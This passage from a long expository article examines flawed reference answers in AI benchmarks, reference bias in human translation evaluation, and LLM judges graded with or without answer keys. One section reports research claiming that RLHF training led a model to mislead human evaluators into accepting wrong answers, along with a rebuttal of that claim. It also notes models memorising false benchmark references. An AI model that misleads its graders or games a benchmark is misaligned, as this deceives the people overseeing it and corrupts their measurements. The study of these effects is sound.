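| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
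| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The order of the models on the full set did not change, but the gaps narrowed. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The repairs may also make the models' scores somewhat too high, because the experts saw the models' attempts and, in some cases, repairs that models had proposed. They were therefore more likely to notice an error when a model had given a plausible alternative.

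Some corrections are also debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question asks what share the target should accept if both are the same model. The original reference was "less than 1", because the chip does slightly different calculations for the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. But an engineer who ran the test might well see a rate just under 1, so the problem may be an ambiguous question rather than a false original reference.

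HLE's selection rule helps explain its error rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft questions have false references (the numbers are invented). A model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly and never gives one of the false answers. If the organisers keep only the questions it fails, they keep 97 questions with correct references and all 30 with false ones. Selection alone raises the share of false references from 3% to 24%.

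*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same effect with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On photographs that a screen of this kind had kept, 36 other models scored 22%, and 48% of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. On the photographs whose labels the researchers had verified, the models scored 44%. The screen had therefore selected for difficulty as well as for wrong labels.

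### The highest score a model should get

False references put a ceiling on the score of a model that knows the right answers. Let e be the share of references that are false, and a the model's true accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on every kind of question. If the model never repeats a false reference, it can match only on the other 1 − e of the questions:

score = (1 − e) × a

If e is 5%, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model with a true accuracy of 94% scores 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%.

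Suppose a second model also gets 94% of the questions with sound references right, but has memorised the false references and repeats all of them. It would score 89.3% + 5% = 94.3%, although its true accuracy would be only 89.3%. Its score would be five points higher than the first model's, even though it is nearly five points less accurate.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for scores based on imperfect verdicts. If the reader accepts a share s of correct answers and a share α of incorrect ones, then:

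score = s × a + α × (1 − a)

For the first model, s is 95% and α is 0. For the second, s is 100% and α is about 47%, because 5 of every 10.7 incorrect answers match a false reference. Solving the formula for a gives a corrected score, but only if the error rates used hold for that model. The two models here answered the same questions and were compared with the same references, yet a correction worked out on one would give the wrong result for the other.

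A score above 1 − e suggests that the model has learned the false references, perhaps because the benchmark was in its training data. But this holds only if e is limited to references that a careful solver would not give. Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions in GSM8K, SVAMP and TabFact was larger than the error rates reported for leading models, so those models scored above 1 − e if e includes every faulty question. Most of the faults were badly written questions, though, and a model can match the reference on those by guessing what the writer meant. If e includes only the one false reference that the team corrected in 300 GSM8K questions, 1 − e is 99.7%. A model can also arrive at a false reference by making the same mistake as its writer. Checking the model's answers to the questions with false references is a more direct test, especially where an ordinary slip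 would not produce the false answer.

### When machine translations are better than the reference

In translation, a system can now lose points for being better than its reference. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, used MQM annotations from WMT's campaigns of 2022 to 2024, in which annotators marked errors in the human references as well as in the systems' translations. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. (In the sixth, Chinese to English in 2023, it came 12th of 16.) In 2024 it ranked first in none of three:

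| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the reference | Reference segments with an error | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% and 48% | Dubformer |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% | GPT-4 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% | Claude 3.5 |

Over the three years, annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. Part of that range comes from how strictly they annotated. The two pairs with the highest shares also had the most marked errors in the machine translations.

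A reference that loses to a system may not be the best that human translators can do. Zouhar and colleagues started from three Czech translations that an agency had supplied for WMT in 2020, but often found them too poor to build on. For example, one source sentence quotes Professor Blair Grubb, a vice-principal at a university, and one of the agency's translations calls him a professor at "Blair Brubb university".

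Kim and colleagues tested how such errors affect metrics by adding them to references deliberately. They took 705 English passages with German, Chinese and Korean references that people had produced by correcting earlier translations, and corrupted each reference in seven ways. They swapped names only where a program had detected some, which was in about half of the passages. Each metric then scored the same machine translation against both the clean reference and the corrupted one. In a sample of 300 pairs per language, native speakers preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

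The table shows how often the translation scored higher with the spoiled reference, which should almost never happen. UniTE, xCOMET and MetricX are learned metrics.

| Planted error | Example | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled letters | "I ahve a book" | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Words left in the source language | "He bought ein Auto" | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
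| A third language | "Está agotado" for "He is tired" | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| A neighbouring sentence instead | "He couldn't get up" for "He is tired" | 0% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| A neighbouring sentence added | "He is tired. He couldn't get up." | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Meaning reversed | "The drug did not improve symptoms" | 6% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped | "Pablo Picasso's painting" for "Vicente Siso's painting" | 98% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 23% |

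Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects swapped names. That is too strong for xCOMET and MetricX, whose scores did not rise in about three-quarters of the cases. They did worse in the passages with the fewest names, where their scores were higher with the spoiled reference 38% and 30% of the time, respectively. Those passages are the most realistic, because 87% of the real reference segments with a name error had exactly one.

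The chrF metric counts shared runs of characters, so changing a name in the reference should lower the score of a translation that has the right name, but the average score rose by 43 points. A published example may explain why. The English sentence, about a device that runs for four hours on a full charge, contains no name, and the "name swap" reworded the whole German reference. The rise was also largest in the passages with the fewest names (49 points) and smallest in those with the most (33 points), as one would expect if the rewording raised scores and the changed names lowered them. The figures of 98% and 95% may therefore reflect how Kim and colleagues made these references more than a weakness in the metrics. The same problem could affect the figures for the learned metrics.

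Swapped names also changed rankings. Nine translation systems form 36 pairs, and with swapped names chrF reversed the order of up to eight of them. The learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, reversed one to three. With references in a third language, the learned metrics reversed three or four pairs and chrF reversed at most one. The other five kinds of error reversed no more than two pairs.

Kim and colleagues then looked at naturally occurring errors. They treated one of the two English–German references from 2024 as a translation and scored it against the other, using only the 288 segments where the first had no marked errors. Its average chrF was 59.9 where the other reference was also clean and 52.2 where that reference was flawed. xCOMET's score also fell, from 0.961 to 0.910, but so did the score of COMETKiwi, which does not use the reference (0.963 to 0.895). The segments with flawed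 references were probably just harder. They also report that chrF's correlation with human ratings became negative on the flawed references. It is unclear what that means, since all 288 translations were free of marked errors and should have had the same human rating.

Combining metrics did not solve the problem. Taking the lower of xCOMET's score and the score from a metric that doesn't use the reference reduced the failure rate for swapped names from 38% to 21%, but mostly by ignoring the reference. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score so that people can look into large disagreements. In their own test, the gap between the two scores was good at revealing untranslated words, but it was no better than chance at revealing swapped names when one of the scores came from xCOMET.

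They suspect the metrics' training is the cause, because a translation model did much better. When they put references with errors in the prompt of Qwen3.5-27B, swapped names barely changed its translations, but each of the other six errors changed them a lot.

### When the candidate seems better than the reference

A reader who thinks the candidate answer is better than the reference may well be wrong, even if several models agree with the candidate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. An automatic verifier then checked about 1,000 of these questions. The reference was right in 65.4% of them and wrong in 23.8%. In the remaining cases, neither answer was right or the question stayed unresolved.

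*Physics* (2025), a university physics benchmark, re-derived the answers to 122 problems on which two models from the same family gave the same answer and disagreed with the reference. It proposed eight corrections, and a second verifier confirmed six. Related models may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

The reader should therefore treat the reference as disputed, not simply pass the candidate:

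1. Give the verdict that the rules require, and record the doubt about the reference separately.
2. Look for evidence that does not come from either answer, such as an original source, a fresh calculation or the output of a program.
3. Ask a second qualified person to judge the question without knowing which answer is the reference.
4. Decide which kind of fault it is. A false reference needs correcting, an incomplete one needs more answers, an outdated one needs a date or an update, and an ambiguous question needs rewriting or removing.
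5. Regrade every model with the repaired reference, and publish the old and new scores together.

The last step matters when a reader examines only one model's failures. If all the corrections come from checking that model's answers, each one will raise its score, while reference errors that lower only other models' scores will remain.

In *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict a character's decisions, three experts answered 176 multiple-choice questions with the answer key hidden. All three chose the reference answer on 157. A fourth expert settled the other 19 and upheld the reference answer every time. But the fourth expert knew which option was the reference, which may have influenced those judgments.

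Even careful adjudication gives a biased result if it covers only mismatches. In an invented set of 100 questions, 10 have false references. A model answers 80 of the other 90 correctly. On the 10 with false references, it gives the right answer six times and repeats the false reference four times. Its true accuracy is 86%, but it matches only 80 + 4 = 84 references. A reader then checks all 16 mismatches and corrects the six false references among them, which raises the score to 90%. The score has gone from two points too low to four points too high, because the reader did not check the four answers that matched false references.

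Vendrow and colleagues call their counts of faults a lower bound because they inspected only questions that at least one model had missed. They could not find faults in questions where every model agreed with the reference answer.

The remedy is to check a random sample of matches as well. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports such a check for a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. For 305 of the questions, the automatic tests had never rejected an answer from any of four models. Experts examined 40 of these, seeing only the question, the layout of the database and the reference query, which they had to run. Three of the 40 reference queries were defective, and examining only rejected answers would have missed all three. That rate of 7.5% would mean about 23 defective queries among the 305, but the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from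 1.6% to 20.4%.

A program that checks references can share their errors too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tasks in which a model must apply written rules, traces mistakes shared by the code that produced the references and the code that replayed them. If both programs implement a rule incorrectly in the same way, their results will agree every time. To find the mistake, someone has to go back to the written rule and work out the answer independently.

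## Whether seeing the reference sways human readers

Even a correct reference answer can lead readers to wrong verdicts. After seeing it, they may mark down another correct answer because its wording differs, or give a wrong answer too much credit because it resembles the reference. BLEU's scores for the two invented sentences about a court ruling had both errors. People are unlikely to err so badly, but they may make similar errors when the differences are subtle.

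The most direct tests of whether seeing a reference sways readers come from machine translation. Many evaluation campaigns gave readers a reference translation instead of the original text, so that the readers needed to know only one language.

### The same translations with four references

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, asked twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or language researchers, to score 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. They worked in four groups of five. Every group scored the same translations, but each had a different professional translation as its reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five other readers, who knew Chinese, compared the machine translations with the source sentences.

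Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases readers. Pairs of readers with the same reference had an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.197, compared with 0.163 for pairs with different references and 0.190 for readers of the source. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74.

One example is the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you." The table gives each group's reference for that sentence and the group's average score, along with the figures for all 100 sentences.

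| Reference for the example | Score, example | Score, all 100 | BLEU, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

The strictest group overall gave this sentence its highest score, and that group's reference was almost identical to the machine translation. But the four references don't quite mean the same thing. "Not everything is up to you" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control". The instructions were to rate how much of the reference's meaning the translation expressed, so a reader who followed them had a reason to take off points. More careful readers would not fix the problem in such cases, because it comes from the question they are asked.

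The sample also makes a large effect more likely, because Fomicheva and Specia chose the 100 sentences whose automatic similarity scores varied most from one reference to another.

### The reply

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-analysed these data and found several errors in the confidence intervals. Fomicheva and Specia had used a method similar to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing a result on many random samples of the data, but their intervals covered too small a share of the recomputed results. They had also drawn only 50 samples, used 20 pairs of readers in each instead of the full number, and sampled without replacement. After Ma and colleagues corrected these errors, the intervals for same-reference and different-reference pairs overlapped. This overlap doesn't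 prove that the two kappas are equal, but it removes the original evidence that they differ.

Ma and colleagues also argued that the gap between the groups' average scores could simply reflect differences between readers. Within one group, where everyone had the same reference, individual readers' averages differed by as much as 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest group averages. This comparison overstates their case, because averages over five readers vary much less than individual readers' averages. By a rough estimate from the published ranges, the four group averages would span only about 0.3 points if the reference had no effect, so the choice of reference probably did affect the scores. But the group with the highest average had the reference with the lowest BLEU, so this doesn't show that readers rewarded similar wording.

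Ma and colleagues then tested directly for unfair scores. Professional translators corrected the machine translation, seeing only that and the source. Crowd workers rated the uncorrected translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version. The corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where the machine made a mistake, so it gives readers little reason to penalise harmless differences in wording. If readers were marking down good translations for unusual wording, those translations would score low against the ordinary reference and high against the corrected version.

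Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of reference bias when they compared people's scores for translations judged against an ordinary reference with scores judged against corrected versions of the translations. Each score was an average of at least 15 ratings. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for the 100 Chinese–English translations and 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU, computed with the ordinary reference, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions.

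Two translations did score low against the ordinary reference and high against the corrected version. In one case the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the English was "A straightforward man", the machine wrote "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple, unpretentious man) and the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are acceptable, but they differ in meaning. Ma and colleagues reasonably say that one such case is not enough to establish bias, but it is an example of the harm in question, because a correct translation lost points when the translator who wrote the reference had chosen another reading.

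The correlations also do not rule out a smaller effect. Ma and colleagues standardised the scores, so their test could not show whether ordinary references lower all scores by a similar amount. Their samples mixed good and bad translations, which are easier to tell apart than translations that are all good. The test makes a strong bias unlikely and shows that people depend on the reference's wording far less than BLEU does.

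Later papers sometimes misreport this result. Kim and colleagues say Ma and colleagues found that low-quality references increase bias and reduce agreement, but Ma and colleagues' 2017 experiments did not compare low-quality references with better ones. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal describe the result accurately in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026), but still argue that readers need the source. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean either man. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a reader who sees the reference but not the source may reject a translation that keeps the ambiguity.

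### Ratings with the source and with the reference

*Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) has a larger data set that allows a more direct comparison. For each of two language pairs, it covers nine systems' translations of 603 sentences from TED talks. Linguists rated every translation from 0 to 100, both against the source and against a reference translation. Nine professional translators also corrected the systems' output, working from the source.

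The table shows how closely the ratings followed two other measures. One is how many edits separate a translation from the nearest of its nine corrected versions, which approximates how much was wrong with it. The other is how many edits separate it from the independent reference that the readers saw. (The correlations are negative, because more edits go with lower ratings. Only their sizes appear here.)

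| Readers compared the translation with | Edits to nearest correction: Dutch–German | Edits to nearest correction: Romanian–Italian | Edits to the reference: Dutch–German | Edits to the reference: Romanian–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| The reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Compared with ratings made without the reference, ratings made with it correlated more strongly with a translation's distance from that reference and less strongly with the amount of correction the translation needed. Bentivogli and colleagues conclude that reference bias affects human ratings too. This is better evidence than the 2016 kappas because it comes from thousands of translations and the same pattern appears in both language pairs. But the correlations don't show how many good translations lost points or how many points they lost.

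Seeing the reference may matter little for ranking whole systems. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), professional translators assessed English–German systems both against the source and against the reference, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be much lower.

Small shifts in ratings matter when a machine and a human translator score nearly the same. At WMT 2019, the organisers reported that several German–English systems, including Facebook's, had reached human parity, meaning that readers' ratings showed no significant difference between machine and human translations. Readers rated the machine translations and one human translation against another human translation, which served as the reference. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and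 Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, points out that the machine translation resembled the reference much more (BLEU 35.9) than the rated human translation did (21.9). The human translator may therefore have lost points for wording that differed from the reference.

Toral asked three readers, two of them translators, to rank the three translations of 317 sentences. They saw the German source alongside the translations, which were in random order. The readers preferred the second human translation to Facebook's in 325 of the 544 comparisons that weren't ties, a significant difference. They also preferred it to the translation that WMT had used as the reference. They had no significant preference between that reference and Facebook's translation, so the claim of parity held only against the weaker human translation.

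Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have played a role, but the new evaluation also gave readers more context and used translators instead of WMT's crowd workers and researchers. The one reader who was not a translator saw no reference, yet preferred Facebook's version to the stronger human translation by 66% to 19%. For English–Russian, WMT's readers had already worked from the source, and Toral's readers still overturned the claim of parity. Changing the readers and the context can evidently reverse a result even when the use of references stays the same, so the German–English reversal only suggests reference bias.

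Many translation researchers avoided the problem by having readers compare translations with the source text instead of a reference. Microsoft's team did so in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), and *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes the literature as mostly favouring this approach. It requires bilingual readers, though, and factual questions often have no source text to compare answers with.

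None of these translation studies tested short factual answers. Seeing the reference probably has a smaller effect on how readers grade those, because checking a name or a date under explicit rules leaves much less room for judgment than rating how much of a sentence's meaning a translation preserves. The effect could still matter for long explanations.

### What readers do without a reference

Without a reference, readers may fall back on their tastes. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), readers scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 under three conditions: seeing the summary alone, with the article, and with a reference summary.

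| Summary by | Summary alone | With the article | With the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | |

GPT-3's summaries scored highest when readers had the article and lowest when they had the reference. The low scores may only mean that GPT-3 selected different facts from the person who wrote the reference. But the high scores are suspect too, because readers gave almost the same scores when they hadn't seen the article and so couldn't know whether a summary was accurate.

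Twelve older systems show the same pattern. Their average scores with the article correlated at 0.93 with their average scores without it and at 0.88 with summary length. In a small check on four readers, a reader's own score without the article predicted their score with it better than other readers' scores with it did. This fits a finding cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) that crowd workers are more likely to judge generated text by its form than by its content.

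Seeing a human text can also correct readers' standards. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) collected 1-to-5 ratings of stories that people and GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrote for the same 200 prompts. Each experiment used different crowd workers. Three English teachers rated all the stories, the human ones first and GPT-2's a week later.

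| Readers | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt: human | Relevance to prompt: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw a human story next to GPT-2's gave GPT-2 lower scores, closer to those the teachers gave. A reference can therefore make people's verdicts more accurate, so a change in scores is not in itself evidence of bias.

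The greater danger is that a reader accepts a wrong answer because it is persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument, but weren't told which answer was correct. They had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. They were still wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers.

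Those figures are for a model before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are expected to rate highly. After RLHF, people accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, although the model was hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues report a similar rise in the acceptance of wrong computer programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

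In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the original RLHF set-up unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The claim that ordinary RLHF made these models more misleading is therefore in serious doubt, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

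The bugs matter less for judging how much a reference helps, because people were already accepting more than 40% of the wrong answers before RLHF. Wen and colleagues did not show any readers the correct answer, so they did not measure how much it would have helped. On this task, though, a reader who had it would only have needed to check which of the two options the model chose. The time limit also matters, because the correct answers came from groups of people who had read the passages without one.

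Experienced readers with no time pressure can do much better. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025), four professional translators assessed English–Portuguese translations, first without the English source and a week later with it. They never saw a reference translation. Their average ratings hardly changed (from 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5 in one test), and when two systems were compared, the same one was rated better in both rounds.

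Individual translators' error counts changed more than the averages did. In the test of a single system, one translator marked 6 errors without the source and 17 with it, while another's count of major errors fell from 26 to 15. Some of this change may come from reading the text a second time. Picinini and Castilho judged that 98% of the errors could be found from the Portuguese alone, but six of the eight exceptions were major. In one, a "steep" mountain ridge had become "incredible". In another, the translation left out a sentence saying that bidders need an account. Both translations read well, so a reader who saw only the Portuguese would have had no reason to suspect an error.

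### Designing the comparison

The reader should not know which model wrote an answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) shows readers the reference answer but hides the model's identity, so that its reputation cannot affect the verdict. Hiding which answer is the reference also helps, when the task allows it. In *TuringAdvice* (2020), readers compared a model's advice with the top-rated human advice from Reddit without knowing which was which. Style can still reveal the model, as InstructGPT's full sentences probably did in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. A reader judging whether a candidate can replace the reference has to know which is which, but with a neutral label such as "first answer", the reader is at least not told that one of them is right.

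The order of the answers needs randomising too. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* shuffled the answers differently for each of its six readers, so any advantage for the answer shown first would tend to cancel out. An item's position in the session can also matter. Fomicheva and Specia's readers agreed most on sentences 20 to 40, and their scores varied less towards the end, possibly from fatigue. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Practice items, short sessions and a different item order for each reader would reduce these effects.

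Some readers barely read what they rate. About 42% of the crowd ratings of stories came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each. *Style Over Substance* (2023) made readers wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, but a delay doesn't ensure that they read. Several translation campaigns included deliberately damaged translations to catch people who scored at random. The same method could measure how much a reference influences readers if the planted items were correct answers in unfamiliar wording and wrong answers that closely resemble the reference.

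Whether to show readers the reference depends on what the verdict is for. *HREF* (2024) collected people's preferences between two responses and deliberately did not show them the human-written response. *CLEV* (2025), in which readers grade answers against a reference, tells them to treat the reference as the main basis for the verdict but encourages them to look up facts and synonyms online. These searches can help readers avoid rejecting a correct answer merely because its terms are unfamiliar.

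A reader can also judge in two steps. They first see the question and the candidate answer, look up what they need, and record a verdict and their confidence. They then see the reference and record a second verdict, without changing the first. Picinini and Castilho's design is similar, with the source text in place of the reference. Judging twice takes longer. Readers may also stick to their first verdict out of pride, so it is worth having another group see the reference from the start.

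The verdicts to investigate are those that change after a reader sees the reference. If a reader first accepts an answer and then rejects it, the reference may have helped them notice a mistake, or it may have led them to abandon a correct verdict. Another person can determine which happened by checking the answer against independent evidence, without seeing the reference or either verdict.

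## Language models as readers

Whether a judge model is given the reference answer often matters more than the model's size.

To grade an answer against a reference, a program fills in a template and sends it to the judge model. Chandak and colleagues print their template, and a chemistry question from their data shows how it works:

1. **Question.** A 14-gram sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. What is the total change in entropy?
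2. **Reference answer.** 0 J/K.
3. **Candidate answer.** 2.89 J/K, from the model Gemma 3 27B.
4. **Instruction.** The candidate matches if it covers everything in the reference, in any words. It may be more specific or add other correct answers. A number must be within 1%. The judge model should check only for a match, not for correctness.
5. **Verdict.** The judge model may reason first, but must end with 1 for a match or 0 for no match. The right verdict here is 0.

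A second template leaves out the reference and instructs the judge model to decide whether, to the best of its knowledge, the response is correct, so the judge model has to do the chemistry itself. The entropy of the gas does rise by 2.88 J/K (half a mole × 8.314 × ln 2), but the surroundings lose the same amount, so the correct answer, the total change, is zero. Gemma left out the surroundings, and a judge model that makes the same mistake will accept its answer. The second template also keeps the 1% rule, although the judge model has no true value to measure the error against.

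### How much the reference helps

Chandak and colleagues compared the two methods on answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the hardest problems in MATH. They used a rule-based program, Math-Verify, to determine which answers were correct. To measure agreement, they used Scott's pi, the version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two readers' pooled rates.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct and a useless judge accepts every answer. Its verdicts are right 70% of the time, but the acceptance rate pooled across the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is 85%, so chance agreement is 74.5% and Scott's pi is −0.18. Now suppose half of the answers are correct, and another judge reliably gives the right verdict for 60% of them and chooses at random for the rest. It is right 80% of the time, but its pi is 0.60.

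| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

About half of the answers were correct, so a pi of 0.98 means agreement on about 99% of all answers, and 0.72 means about 86%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given the reference answer did far better than a model nearly 400 times its size that wasn't.

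The fourth row shows that two methods can give similar total scores even when one of them misjudges many individual problems. Judging each option separately put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, and matching against the reference put it at about 52%. But a pi of 0.43 means the first method gave the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the problems.

MATH is a favourable test for judge models that have the reference answer, because the answers are numbers and short expressions, and Math-Verify also compares them with the reference. If a reference were wrong, a judge model that had worked out the right answer itself would lose credit.

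Chandak and colleagues graded answers to their filtered MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions by hand. The two human graders agreed with each other very closely. Judge models that had the reference answer, including Qwen3-4B, agreed with the humans almost as closely, and all the judge models without it did worse. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without the reference, over 80% of their errors were accepting answers that the humans had marked wrong, so their grades would overstate a model's accuracy.

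The human graders also used the reference answers, so these results show only that recent models can apply an answer key about as well as people.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison on a wider range of reasoning questions. It has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. At least two people checked every label.

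| Judge model | With the reference | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |

The smallest of these models did slightly better with the reference than the largest did without it. But a reference didn't help Llama 3.2 1B, which scored about 44% with or without one, worse than guessing.

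### References that the judge model writes

When no reference exists, the judge model can write one. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven judge models answer each question themselves, then put each model's answer into its own grading prompt as the reference. On MMLU-Pro, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging for judge models that could answer more than half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

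The method may help because seeing an answer makes judge models too likely to accept it. With ordinary judging on MMLU-Pro, the share of answers accepted by each of the eleven models was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

Writing a reference first can cause the opposite error. Chen and colleagues' formula for a judge that works out its own answer applies almost directly here. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If a judge model answers half the questions correctly and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it will accept 50% of correct candidates and about 6% of incorrect ones. Most of its errors will then come from rejecting correct answers, a risk that Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

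A judge model also still accepts mistakes that it makes itself. If it omits the surroundings in the nitrogen question, it will write 2.88 J/K as its reference and accept Gemma's 2.89.

Lin and colleagues recommend choosing judge models by how well they answer the questions, because answering and judging became more closely related when the judges wrote their own reference answers. The correlation between the two, after controlling for whether the candidate answer was correct, rose by about 0.35 on average. Some of that increase is built into the method, since a judge that compares candidates with its own answer will judge better when that answer is right.

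### False references

*Judging Against the Reference* tests what happens when the reference contradicts what a judge model has learned. Each question had a true reference, a false reference, and two candidate sentences, one agreeing with each reference. Thirteen judge models graded both candidates against both references, using SimpleQA's instructions.

Some of the false references were random answers of the same type, such as "Bing Russell" in place of "Shere Khan" for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" in place of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. In the first example, a judge model that follows the reference should accept a candidate that names Bing Russell and reject one that names Shere Khan.

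The table shows grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science questions on which most of the judge models did worst. The two columns for true references differ because they use different false candidates.

| Judge model | True reference (random test) | Random false reference | True reference (plausible test) | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
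| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The paper concludes that all judge models lose substantial accuracy when given a false reference, and that this is a fundamental limitation of the method. GPT-5's results contradict both claims. It lost at most 2.8 points across four datasets and both kinds of false reference, plausible and random. GPT-5 wrote the plausible references, but having written them can't explain why it also did well on the random ones.

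Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. Instructing GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its loss on SciQ with random false references from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points. In one published example, the judge model wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected the candidate that matched the reference.

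But the prompting tests covered only GPT-4o, and models trained to reason at length often did better. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. The thinking version of the much smaller Qwen3-4B still lost 40.0. The results therefore show a serious weakness in many models from 2024 and 2025, though it was largely gone in GPT-5 by August 2025.

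The test also makes conflict more likely than it would be in practice. The researchers kept only false references that contradicted the judge models' own answers. In a separate test, they used a judge model's own wrong answer as the false reference, and the loss almost disappeared. Real benchmark errors can be mistakes that a judge model would make too, in which case the reference would not conflict with the model's answer.

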